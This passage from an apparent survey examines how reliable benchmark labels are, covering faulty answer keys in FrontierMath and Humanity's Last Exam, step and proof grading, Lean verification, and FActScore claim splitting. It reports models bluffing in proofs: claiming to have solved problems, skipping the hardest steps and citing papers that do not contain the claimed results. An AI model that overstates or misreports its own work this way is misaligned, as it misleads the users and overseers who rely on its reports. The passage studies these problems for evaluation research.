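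All the models' scores rose, and their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. One would expect stable rankings if the faulty problems removed about the same share of each model's correct answers. The effect on scores can still be large. If no model could get credit for any of the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3, a model with a true accuracy of 87% would have scored only about 50% on the old version. The real loss was probably smaller, since a model can sometimes guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous problem.

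### Why the early reviews found so little

Epoch AI's announcements don't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. Bad luck in choosing the subsample is a very unlikely cause, because if 42% of the problems were faulty, even a random sample of 20 would contain no more than one faulty problem only about 3 times in 10,000. The benchmark's later growth doesn't explain much of the gap either, since the added Tier 4 had a slightly lower share of faulty problems than the rest.

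The early reviewers therefore probably missed most of the errors in their subsample. If the true error rate there was near 42%, they caught about one in eight. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer with less time can read the author's solution and agree that each step looks reasonable, but can easily miss a small mistake in a long calculation. To catch it, someone usually has to solve the problem independently.

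Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private so that models can't train on them, which made errors harder to find. It published only five samples at launch. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to part of it, but few other outsiders could look for mistakes.

Comparing the key with models' answers would not have helped find the faults in 2024 either, because the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Suppose that 42 of every 100 problems are faulty and that models never get credit for those. A model that scores 2% misses 98 problems, and 43% of them are faulty, barely more than the 42% in the whole set. If a model instead solves 87% of the sound problems, it misses the 42 faulty ones and only seven or eight others, so about 85% of the problems it misses are faulty.

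By October 2025, there were signs of errors in the benchmark, but Epoch AI interpreted them mainly as signs of difficulty. It pooled 127 runs by various models and found that none had solved 125 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. It then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, all of which failed. After allowing 10% for errors, Epoch AI concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach for the models of the time. But a problem with a wrong key produces the same results as one that is too hard. Given what the later review found, many of those 125 problems were probably faulty.

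### Humanity's Last Exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In an earlier audit, the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

The team worked in two stages:

1. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution. Several models made eight attempts at the question, and software compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then weighed this evidence and accepted a question only if they had positive grounds to believe that both the question and the answer were sound.
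2. For questions that looked faulty but repairable, two expert teams proposed corrections independently. Models contributed further proposals, and internal experts settled the final version. The repairs had to preserve what the question was meant to test.

The first stage verified 668 questions as they stood (27%), and the second produced 1,143 revised ones (46%). The other 689 (28%), which are not necessarily wrong, remained uncertain, for example because the experts disagreed or because an answer depended on unusual assumptions or knowledge that they lacked.

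Some corrections are clear-cut. One medical answer gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage causing a complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye. Other corrections are more debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects it. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer could reasonably defend the original.

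Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, with GPT-5.2 rising from 33.4% to 43.3%. The seven models in the published table stayed in the same order, except that the revision broke a tie. But on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% and moved from third place to first.

A revised question was not necessarily mislabelled. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points overall and 38 on the changed questions. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the text-only set used for the scores, and most of the other models' gains imply nearly the same share. That is well below the 46% of all questions that the team revised, so many revisions probably affected only the written solution, which is not used to make the label.

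The wrong keys also distorted calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the revision. The model had looked badly overconfident partly because answers it was confident in, and had right, were often marked wrong under the old key.

### Easy problems and strong models

GSM8K problems are far easier to check than research mathematics, yet Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 of the 300 they sampled for being poorly written and corrected the answer to one more. GSM8K-Platinum, the full revision of the test set, keeps 1,209 of the original 1,319 problems, according to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026). It drops the other 110 (8.3%) and corrects wrong labels among those it keeps.

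Such faults matter more as models improve. Let b be the share of problems on which a faulty question or key causes a good answer to be marked wrong, and e the model's true error rate on the other problems. The share of its measured failures that come from the benchmark is then

b / (b + (1 − b)e)

When b is 2%, the benchmark causes 4% of a model's failures if the model's true error rate (its error rate on sound problems) is 50%, 29% if the true rate is 5%, and 80% if it is 0.5%. Doubling the true error rate from 0.5% to 1% would raise the measured rate only from 2.5% to 3.0%.

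In the sample of 300, the models of early 2025 made an average of 10.1 errors each before the clean-up and 5.2 after it, so about half of their apparent errors were due to faults in the benchmark. For SVAMP, the share was 77%. The remaining errors were real, and Vendrow and colleagues stress that researchers can miss real errors when they blame the last few failures on bad labels.

On average, a model lost only about five points on the 27 faulty problems, so it must have given the stored answer to roughly 22 of them. Models may have inferred what a badly worded problem meant, or the published answers may have been in their training data. Comparing one model's answers with the key would therefore have exposed only a small share of the faulty problems.

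*KisMATH* (2025) examined disagreements between OpenAI's o3 model and the answer key on a set of 1,000 GSM8K problems, and found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions. That is 2% of the problems, compared with the 9% that Vendrow and colleagues found by inspecting every problem that at least one of several models got wrong. The two teams may also have differed in how strictly they judged ambiguous wording.

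### Finding faults by comparing models

Having experts solve every problem is slow, so auditors often use models to choose which problems to inspect. The key is suspect when several models agree on a different answer, and the question may be ambiguous when the models disagree with each other. On hard benchmarks, auditors also inspect questions that a strong model always misses.

Ansari and colleagues used this last method for four of their six physics benchmarks and had experts inspect only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt. For the other two, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly.

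| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100, always missed | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 56 of 100, always missed | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100, always missed | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202, always missed | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Not known | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | Not known | 2 |

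Model error explained only 12 of the 250 always-missed questions. The audit left out every question that the model sometimes got right, so this low count doesn't mean that the model almost never makes mistakes. CritPt and CMT-Benchmark give a better idea of how common faulty questions and keys are, with shares of 38% and 60%. FrontierMath's 42% is therefore not an outlier among expert-written benchmarks.

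Choosing questions this way misses a wrong key when the models' answers match it. The models may repeat a common misconception that the key's author also held, or they may have memorised the published answer. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their error counts as a lower bound. The method also mostly finds faults that lower scores, as do audits of coding tasks that start from failures, so correcting the faults nearly always raises scores.

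This effect can be strong. The audit of HLE-Physics removed 86 of its 202 questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the model had got all 86 wrong in the original test, deleting them would have raised its score to 82%. The higher score is therefore not independent evidence that the questions were faulty, and the only evidence for that is the experts' judgement of each one. Ansari and colleagues reply that in many cases the model's solution was correct and the stored answer wrong, so they were not just discarding hard questions.

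Choosing which questions to review based on one model's failures may also favour that model. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points after the audit. On CMT-Benchmark, where experts reviewed every question, its lead shrank from 7.5 to 2.0 points. Both benchmarks are small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Human review is the main safeguard against false alarms. Models can agree with each other and still be wrong, so Zhai and colleagues used agreement only to decide what experts should look at again, never as proof. Experts can also find errors that the models miss. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged about a third of the 350 problems, or roughly 117, but version 2 corrected or removed 147, so the original review missed at least about 30 faulty problems.

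Reviewers also make mistakes when they correct answer keys. Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels with those of MMLU-Redux, an expert revision of a large set of exam questions, on 100 questions that both teams had checked. The labels differed on one question, where an MMLU-Redux reviewer had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Auditors can estimate how many faults the models overlooked by having experts solve a random sample of the unflagged problems. If there are 1,000 unflagged problems and experts find faults in 5 of the 100 they sample, the estimate is about 50 faulty problems among the 1,000, though with a sample of that size the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 113.

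## What a correct final answer leaves unchecked

Even a perfect answer key can be used to check only the final answer, not the steps that led to it. A solver can drop two minus signs and still get the right answer if the errors cancel. Solvers can also reach the right number by guessing from a pattern, or by checking a general claim on a few small cases and assuming the rest.

Suppose a solver must find how many regions form inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of five points on it, with no three lines crossing at the same point. The solver counts the regions for one to four points, notices that the number doubles each time, and answers 16.

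| Points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions by the doubling rule | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Actual regions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |

If a model assumes that each new point on a circle doubles the number of regions, it gets 16 regions for five points. This matches the key, but the doubling rule is false and fails at six points. A valid argument starts with one region, then adds one for every line joining two points and one for every crossing. Five points give 10 lines and 5 crossings, so there are 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 regions. Six points give 15 lines and 15 crossings, so there are 31 regions, while doubling gives 32.

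When a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, the label "correct" is accurate if it covers only the answer, but it is a false accept if someone reads it as a judgment of the reasoning.

### Labels for single steps

One remedy is to have people label every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) to train a reward model, which scores solutions. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels for the steps in 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote for MATH problems. A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The negative label also covers some steps that are unreasonable but not false.

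The labellers could see the target answer but no reference solution, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one method. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. That is a fairly low threshold for ground truth, although the team kept mixing test questions into the labelling work and removed labellers whose work got worse.

PRM800K can't be used to estimate how often bad reasoning leads to a right answer, because the team mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers, and only 14% of the solutions ended correctly. But a smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the problem was common enough to matter. The team trained reward models on identical solutions, labelled either by checking the target answer or by using a larger reward model that passed a solution only if it judged every step acceptable. The larger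 model's labels produced better reward models, and Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often solutions with correct final answers contain errors. Experts marked the first wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, or confirmed that there was none. Errors included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications.

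One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model's solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gets cos(−28°). The next step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true but leads to 28 instead of the correct answer, 152. The label marks the false identity as the error and doesn't cover the later steps, because people could argue about whether a valid step from a false premise is correct.

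The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam for the task. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, which OpenAI had chosen not to do. Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same label, and discarded the solution if no three agreed.

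| Source of problems | Right answers with a flawed step | First three annotators agreed, flawed solutions | First three annotators agreed, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

At the Omni-MATH rate, a model that answers 60% of the problems correctly would have sound solutions to only 29% of them. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may reason more carefully, but the share of correct answers with flawed solutions rises steeply as problems get harder.

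The agreement figures are inflated because they exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded. If the discards were spread evenly, the first three annotators agreed on only about a third of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Agreement was this low partly because they had to pick the same step, which is harder than agreeing that a solution contains an error. Models also do worse when they have to identify the step. *FaithSieve* (2026) had experts label olympiad-style proofs by GPT-4o in a similar way. GPT-5.4 matched their judgement of whether a proof was correct in 88.3% of cases, but matched their exact label, which includes the step, in only 72.3%.

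Many teams label steps automatically instead. A common method is to have a model continue the solution several times from a given step, then use the share of continuations that reach the target answer to estimate whether the step is correct. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes this method as noisy. The label still depends on the final answer, so a wrong step can look right if the model notices the mistake and recovers, or guesses well.

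### Mathematicians marking whole proofs

Some problems have no final answer to compare because the task is to prove a given statement. In spring 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the country's strongest school students. Each model attempted each problem four times. Two judges from a panel of four independently marked each solution out of 7. All four had been on their countries' international olympiad teams or had reached the last stage of selection.

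The contest publishes no marking scheme, so the judges wrote one. Problem 1 is about the digits of nᵏ in base 2n. A solution earned 1 point for finding a formula for the digits, 3 for rewriting it in a form that was easy to bound, 2 for bounding it and 1 for finishing the argument. A valid approach that didn't fit the scheme could also earn points.

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 12.6 of the 42 points (30%), and seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. Yet on AIME, where only the final answer counts, leading models were already doing as well as top human contestants.

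Problem 5 is to find every k for which the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) to C(n, n) is divisible by n + 1 for every n. Trying n = 2 rules out every odd k, because the sum is then 2ᵏ + 2, which is divisible by 3 only when k is even. A few more small cases suggest that every even k works. That answer is correct and would get full credit under an answer key, but the judges wanted a proof for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. The model QwQ found that all even numbers work but put only 2 in its final box. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods that reward a single boxed answer.

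The judges most often found that a solution's first error was in its logic. The arithmetic was usually correct, so a calculation check like FacTool's would have missed the main type of error. Models frequently tested a pattern on small numbers and then claimed it held in general, and they almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

The published scores average the two judges' marks, which hides any disagreement between them. The judges also marked the top four models in a later round, where the solutions were not fully anonymous. Neither the averaging nor the incomplete anonymity could plausibly explain a gap this large.

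Replacing the human judges with language models would have produced very different scores, even though the models had the marking scheme and a correct solution. The human judges gave QwQ 1.2 points, while o3-mini gave it 23.8 and ranked it first.

### Proof benchmarks in 2026

Later benchmarks use more graders and harder mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well automatic graders judge university-level proofs, used 48 experts, who each marked problems in their own field. Their scale has six levels from 0 to 1, with 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for a flaw in the exposition. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

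Automatic graders have improved since *Proof or Bluff?*, but they still make many mistakes. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a model judged 600 proofs eight times each, and its overall verdict matched the human label for 85.9% of them. The paper reports 8.7% false accepts and 18.1% false rejects, which fit its other results only if they are shares of the proofs the model accepted and rejected, respectively. On that reading, the model accepted roughly 7% of the flawed proofs and rejected roughly 21% of the sound ones. Many of the false rejects occurred because a single vote against a proof was enough to fail it. People accepted 68% of the proofs with exactly one such vote.

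First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. Its first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and the organisers found some of the AI proofs nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, recruited 30 referees, and two or three of them reviewed each of 39 anonymous solutions. The solutions received one of four grades:

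- essentially flawless;
- needs minor revisions, with a few errors that are easy to correct;
- needs major revisions, because a flaw would take significant work to repair;
- rejected, because the strategy may be beyond saving.

The first two grades counted as a pass, so "correct" has a looser meaning here than in most benchmarks. A proof with small errors can pass, as it could at a journal. The line between passing and failing was also hard to draw, and Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the results as ranges, with six or seven of the ten problems for the best system, ProofCouncil, and four or five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The referees complained that solutions often treated routine parts meticulously and skipped over the hardest steps, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A grader who skims such a proof could easily pass it.

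In the third round, in October 2026, thirty reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and deducted points for wrong solutions to discourage bluffing. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, which combines several companies' models, solved 9 of the 10 problems and GPT-6 Astra alone solved 7. Together, the systems solved all ten. In spring 2025, the best model had earned 30% of the points on problems for school students, so findings about how badly models write proofs go out of date quickly. Other skills lag behind correctness, and the reviewers thought that only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions cited earlier work adequately.

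### Proofs that software checks

Expert referees are scarce, and they can miss an error in a long argument. A proof assistant such as Lean avoids this by checking proofs written in a formal language. The label comes about like this:

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean, along with a definition of every concept in it that Lean's library lacks.
2. A person or a model writes a proof in the same language.
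3. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. One gap is enough for the proof to fail.
4. Someone confirms that the proof contains no placeholders for missing steps and no extra axioms.
5. Someone compares the formal statement with the one that people care about.

None of these steps needs a target answer, so a proof can get a reliable label even if nobody knew beforehand whether the statement was true. That happened in November 2026 with VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. VP contains the families of polynomials that can be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. VNP includes all of VP, and the question was whether it contains anything else. AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI each produced a proof that it does.

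Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and its Lean version has roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files. 张 (2026) reported for a Chinese newspaper, in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, that OpenAI's proof appeared about four hours later, also with a formal version, and differs at some key points.

Lean has checked the reasoning in the 73,000 lines, so a mathematician who wants to know whether the label is right only has to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on carefully. These definitions include what counts as a computation and how its size may grow. If one had accidentally allowed additions but no multiplications, the theorem would have been easy to prove, and Lean would still have accepted the proof. A statement whose conditions contradict each other is even easier to prove, because anything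 follows from a contradiction. Formal specifications of programs have the same weakness.

Even for a prominent result, a proof checked in Lean may not establish the theorem that was announced. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it must take to solve a basic problem in logic. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. The label "proved" then applies only to the weaker theorem, and the stronger one needs other evidence. For Anthropic's proof, AI models compared the Lean version with the printed one, which Lean can't do because the printed version isn't written in its language.

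Comparing formal statements with the original problems also takes time when there are many of them. In October 2026, OpenAI published 372 results on open problems, and about 156 of them (42%) came with a complete Lean proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that four days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

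A benchmark can make the comparison easier by fixing its problems in advance, so that each statement needs checking only once for all models. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and four other models solved none. Low scores on such a benchmark are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the problems anyone could solve. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an earlier attempt on a broader set, which resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems.

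Lean's verdicts are much less reliable when the proof is written in ordinary language, because software must then translate the argument as well as the statement. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that does this translation on 137 proofs from its user studies. Of the 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a false-reject rate of 27%. A proof that Lean accepts does establish the formal statement, but a rejection may come from an error in the proof, a step too brief for Lean to verify, or a bad translation.

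## Splitting open text into claims and labelling each one

A biography or an answer about history comes with no test suite, target answer or formal statement, so people have to decide whether it is correct. A single verdict on the whole text is usually too coarse. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of these pieces but not others.

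Min and colleagues split biographies into short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and had people label each sentence. They called these sentences "atomic facts", but "atomic claims" is a better name because many turned out to be false. Labelling them separately distinguishes a biography with one wrong date from one that is mostly invented. If each biography got a single label and one error made it incorrect, both would get the same label. A middle label such as "partly supported" would separate the two, but annotators may disagree about where it begins.

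### The FActScore procedure

FActScore is the name of both the method and the resulting score. The models in the study are long obsolete, but much later work on long answers still splits the text into claims and checks each one. The human labelling had four steps:

1. The team drew 183 people from Wikidata, a public database, all of whom had Wikipedia pages. They sampled evenly from 20 groups, formed from five levels of fame and four regions of the world.
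2. They asked three systems for a biography of each person. InstructGPT and ChatGPT were OpenAI models, and PerplexityAI combined a language model with a search engine. Replies that declined to answer dropped out.
3. InstructGPT drafted a list of atomic claims for each sentence, and annotators revised the list. They split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.
4. Other annotators, with experience in fact-checking, labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. "Not supported" means that the English Wikipedia either contradicts the claim or offers no evidence for it.

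Some irrelevant claims are about the wrong person. When asked about John Estes, one system wrote a sentence about the actor William Estes, and the annotators labelled every claim in it irrelevant. Other irrelevant claims depend on an earlier claim that was unsupported. One biography lists *Maalaala Mo Kaya* among the TV shows in which Ylona Garcia has appeared. Wikipedia doesn't support the claim that she appeared in it, so the claim that it is a TV show is irrelevant, whether or not it is true.

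### Factual precision

The score for one response is its factual precision, the share of its claims that the source supports. If A is the list of atomic claims in the response and C is the source, then

precision = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

A model's FActScore is the average precision of its responses, leaving out those in which it declined to answer. The definition makes three assumptions:

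- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
- All claims are equally important.
- The pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these conditions reasonably well. Most statements in a biography are specific and objective. The method would work much less well for a debate about economic policy.

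| System | Claims per biography | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% |

ChatGPT's score, for example, is 50.0 / (50.0 + 27.5 + 8.3) = 58.3%. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones do. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, so leaving out irrelevant claims would raise its score from 71.5% to roughly 85%. The score therefore measures relevance as well as accuracy.

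### One biography, split two ways

Take an invented biography of two sentences: "Marta Lind is a Swedish chemist and novelist. She studied in Uppsala and published her first novel, *Winter Salt*, in 1998." Suppose an encyclopedia confirms all of this except that Lind studied in Lund and the novel came out in 1996. An annotator might split the text into three claims:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Lind is a Swedish chemist and novelist | Supported |
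| Lind studied in Uppsala | Not supported |
| Lind published her first novel, *Winter Salt*, in 1998 | Not supported |

The precision is 1/3, or 33%. Another annotator might split the same text into seven:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Lind is Swedish | Supported |
| Lind is a chemist | Supported |
| Lind is a novelist | Supported |
| Lind studied in Uppsala | Not supported |
| Lind published a novel called *Winter Salt* | Supported |
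| *Winter Salt* was her first novel | Supported |
| *Winter Salt* came out in 1998 | Not supported |

Now the precision is 5/7, or 71%, although neither the text nor the encyclopedia has changed. Labelling whole sentences would give 50%, and labelling the whole text would give 0%.

Finer splitting can also lower a score. Suppose a text reads "Lind is a novelist. She won the Nordic Poetry Prize in Oslo in 2003", and the prize does not exist. With one claim per sentence, the precision is 50%. If the place and the year become separate claims, it falls to 25%, because the invented prize now produces three false claims instead of one.

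Real biographies show the same sensitivity. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several automatic splitting methods to biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models. The methods produced between 20.0 and 42.3 claims per biography on average, counting only claims that followed from the original text. The FActScores also differed, and the method with the most claims gave lower scores than most of the others. One method, based on a grammatical parser, turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to state anywhere. Such a claim counts against the model that wrote the biography, even though the splitter introduced it. Wanner and colleagues therefore recommend deleting any claim that the original sentence doesn't support.

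Model rankings are much more stable than the scores. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) compared three automatic versions of FActScore on the same biographies. GPT-4 scored 73.1% and 59.9% in two versions that used the same model to split the text but different models to check the claims. It scored 50.1% in the third, which used other models for both steps. The ten models compared stayed in almost the same order, apart from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which swapped places in one version. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from its FActScore unless they know the procedure behind it, but comparisons under one procedure are more useful.

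### How small a claim should be

A guideline that asks for "one piece of information" per claim doesn't specify how finely to split the text. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a two-sentence text. The first sentence places France in Europe, and the second gives its 2026 population as 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. One existing method keeps the second sentence whole, which makes two claims. If only the year is wrong, the entire population claim fails and the precision is 50%. Another method splits the text into four claims, one of which is that France has a population of 64.5 million. This claim omits the year and the exclusion, so an annotator who finds a figure that includes the overseas departments may reject it.

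Liu and colleagues attach the year and the exclusion to the main claim as qualifiers. A checker sees the claim and its qualifiers together but can reject any one part, and each part is scored separately. If only the year is wrong, three of the four parts are correct and the score is 75%. Liu and colleagues also count repeated parts only once. If a sentence says that Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians, both trophy claims need the club as context, but the club counts once because the text mentions it only once.

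On 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, their automatic scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 points on average, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for the two older methods. The improvement is small, and the human scores also depend on how Min and colleagues' annotators split the text.

Repetition was built into the original FActScore method. One of the examples that showed InstructGPT how to split text is a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, and five of its claims build on each other. The first is that Collins became an astronaut, and each later claim repeats the previous one and adds a detail: he belonged to the third group, the group had been selected, NASA had selected it, and this happened in 1963. An error in the year alone would make only one of the five claims false, but all five would be false if Collins had never been an astronaut.

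To limit this effect, Min and colleagues told annotators to judge what each claim adds to the one before it. Suppose a biography produces the claims "He won the Grammy Award" and "He won the Grammy Award in 2013", but the man won an Academy Award that year instead. Under the guidelines, annotators label the first claim "not supported" and the second "supported", because the year is right. This avoids penalising the same mistake twice, but it labels a sentence "supported" even though it is false when read by itself. An error detector that correctly rejected the sentence would be marked wrong.

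### Pronouns and missing context

A claim such as "It does not have a king" can't be labelled until someone replaces "it" with the name of a country. Other missing context is harder to restore. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) discuss an example in *Factcheck-Bench*, where an answer about Canada adds that Elizabeth II is also the queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms. "Other" means "other than Canada", so copying the words into a separate claim loses part of the meaning. They suggest writing either 16 realms including Canada or 15 excluding it.

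A claim can look complete but lack the context needed to check it correctly. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes a claim about John Smith's view of government regulations. The claim omits that he was speaking in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false, even though this doesn't contradict the original sentence. The paper therefore proposes to judge whether a claim has enough context by how the missing context affects the fact-checking result, instead of asking people whether the claim seems complete.

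Min and colleagues handled some of this context outside the claim. A splitter may extract "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" from a sentence saying that she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while she was at the Sorbonne. Annotators had to reject this claim if she was there only at times other than when she won the prize. The label is therefore correct only when read with the original sentence, and anyone who reuses the claims without the text may misread it.

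Models rarely distort the text when they split it into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one misstated the response, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. Two faithful lists of claims from the same response can still differ greatly in length.

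### What to check and how much it counts

Questions, instructions and opinions can't be true or false in the way a benchmark needs. Wang and colleagues sorted claims into factual claims, opinions, non-claims and a final category for phrases such as "As a language model, I cannot". Of 678 claims, 661 needed checking, 16 were opinions and one was not a claim. A model given this sorting task can miss factual statements. ChatGPT missed 46 of the 277 sentences that people had identified as containing one, so any errors in those sentences would have gone unchecked.

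Annotation guidelines also need a rule for separating fact from opinion. Min and colleagues kept subjective statements and told annotators to accept them if they were reasonable in light of Wikipedia. Under this rule, a claim that an actor's breakthrough came with *Parasite* counts as supported if the film was at least one of the important films in his career. Another guideline could exclude the claim as opinion, which would remove it from both the number of supported claims and the total.

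Weighting every claim equally can hide a serious error among minor facts, as in the earlier ambulance example. The Factcheck-Bench annotators rated the importance of each claim, putting 419 of the 678 claims in the top category, 227 in the middle and 32 at the bottom. With so many claims rated at the top, a weighted score would probably differ little from an unweighted one. Annotators may need a stricter scale, or a limit on how many claims they can place in the top category.

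### Do people split a text the same way?

Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed rules for pronouns, conditions and lists, and revised them several times. People then used the rules to split 13 German administrative documents, and seven language models applied them to 800. Agreement still varied widely among people, among models, and between people and models. The splits differed most in how finely they divided conditions and lists, and in whether they repeated the context in each claim. Even "The dog was brown and very tall" can be one claim or two. The evidence about people is limited because two annotators independently split only three of the documents.

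*VISTA* (2025), a study of claims in conversations, found much better agreement. On average, two annotators' lists had 75% of their combined claims in common. But these annotators started from the same automatically generated list and could add, edit or delete claims. A shared draft makes the lists more alike, partly because people keep splits they would not have chosen themselves. It is useful if the aim is consistency, but the resulting agreement doesn't show that the draft split the text correctly.

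The Factcheck-Bench annotators also started from drafts, in this case by ChatGPT, but ended up with a different number of claims for 66 of the 277 sentences that contained factual statements. ChatGPT had split 48 of these sentences into more claims than the annotators did, and 18 into fewer.

A benchmark for error detectors can avoid part of this problem by giving every detector the same published list of claims. Scoring a new model is harder, because each new response has to be split into claims.

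### Claims, sentences and whole responses in Factcheck-Bench

Factcheck-Bench provides labels at three levels for each of 94 ChatGPT responses. Annotators split each response into sentences and each sentence into claims. The team had found that ChatGPT tended to lose or invent information when it split a whole response into claims at once.

| Level | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 678, of which 661 needed checking | 159 false (24%), 30 undecided |
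| Sentences | 311, of which 277 contained factual statements | 16 beyond repair, so annotators deleted them |
| Responses | 94 | 61 counted as containing errors (65%) |

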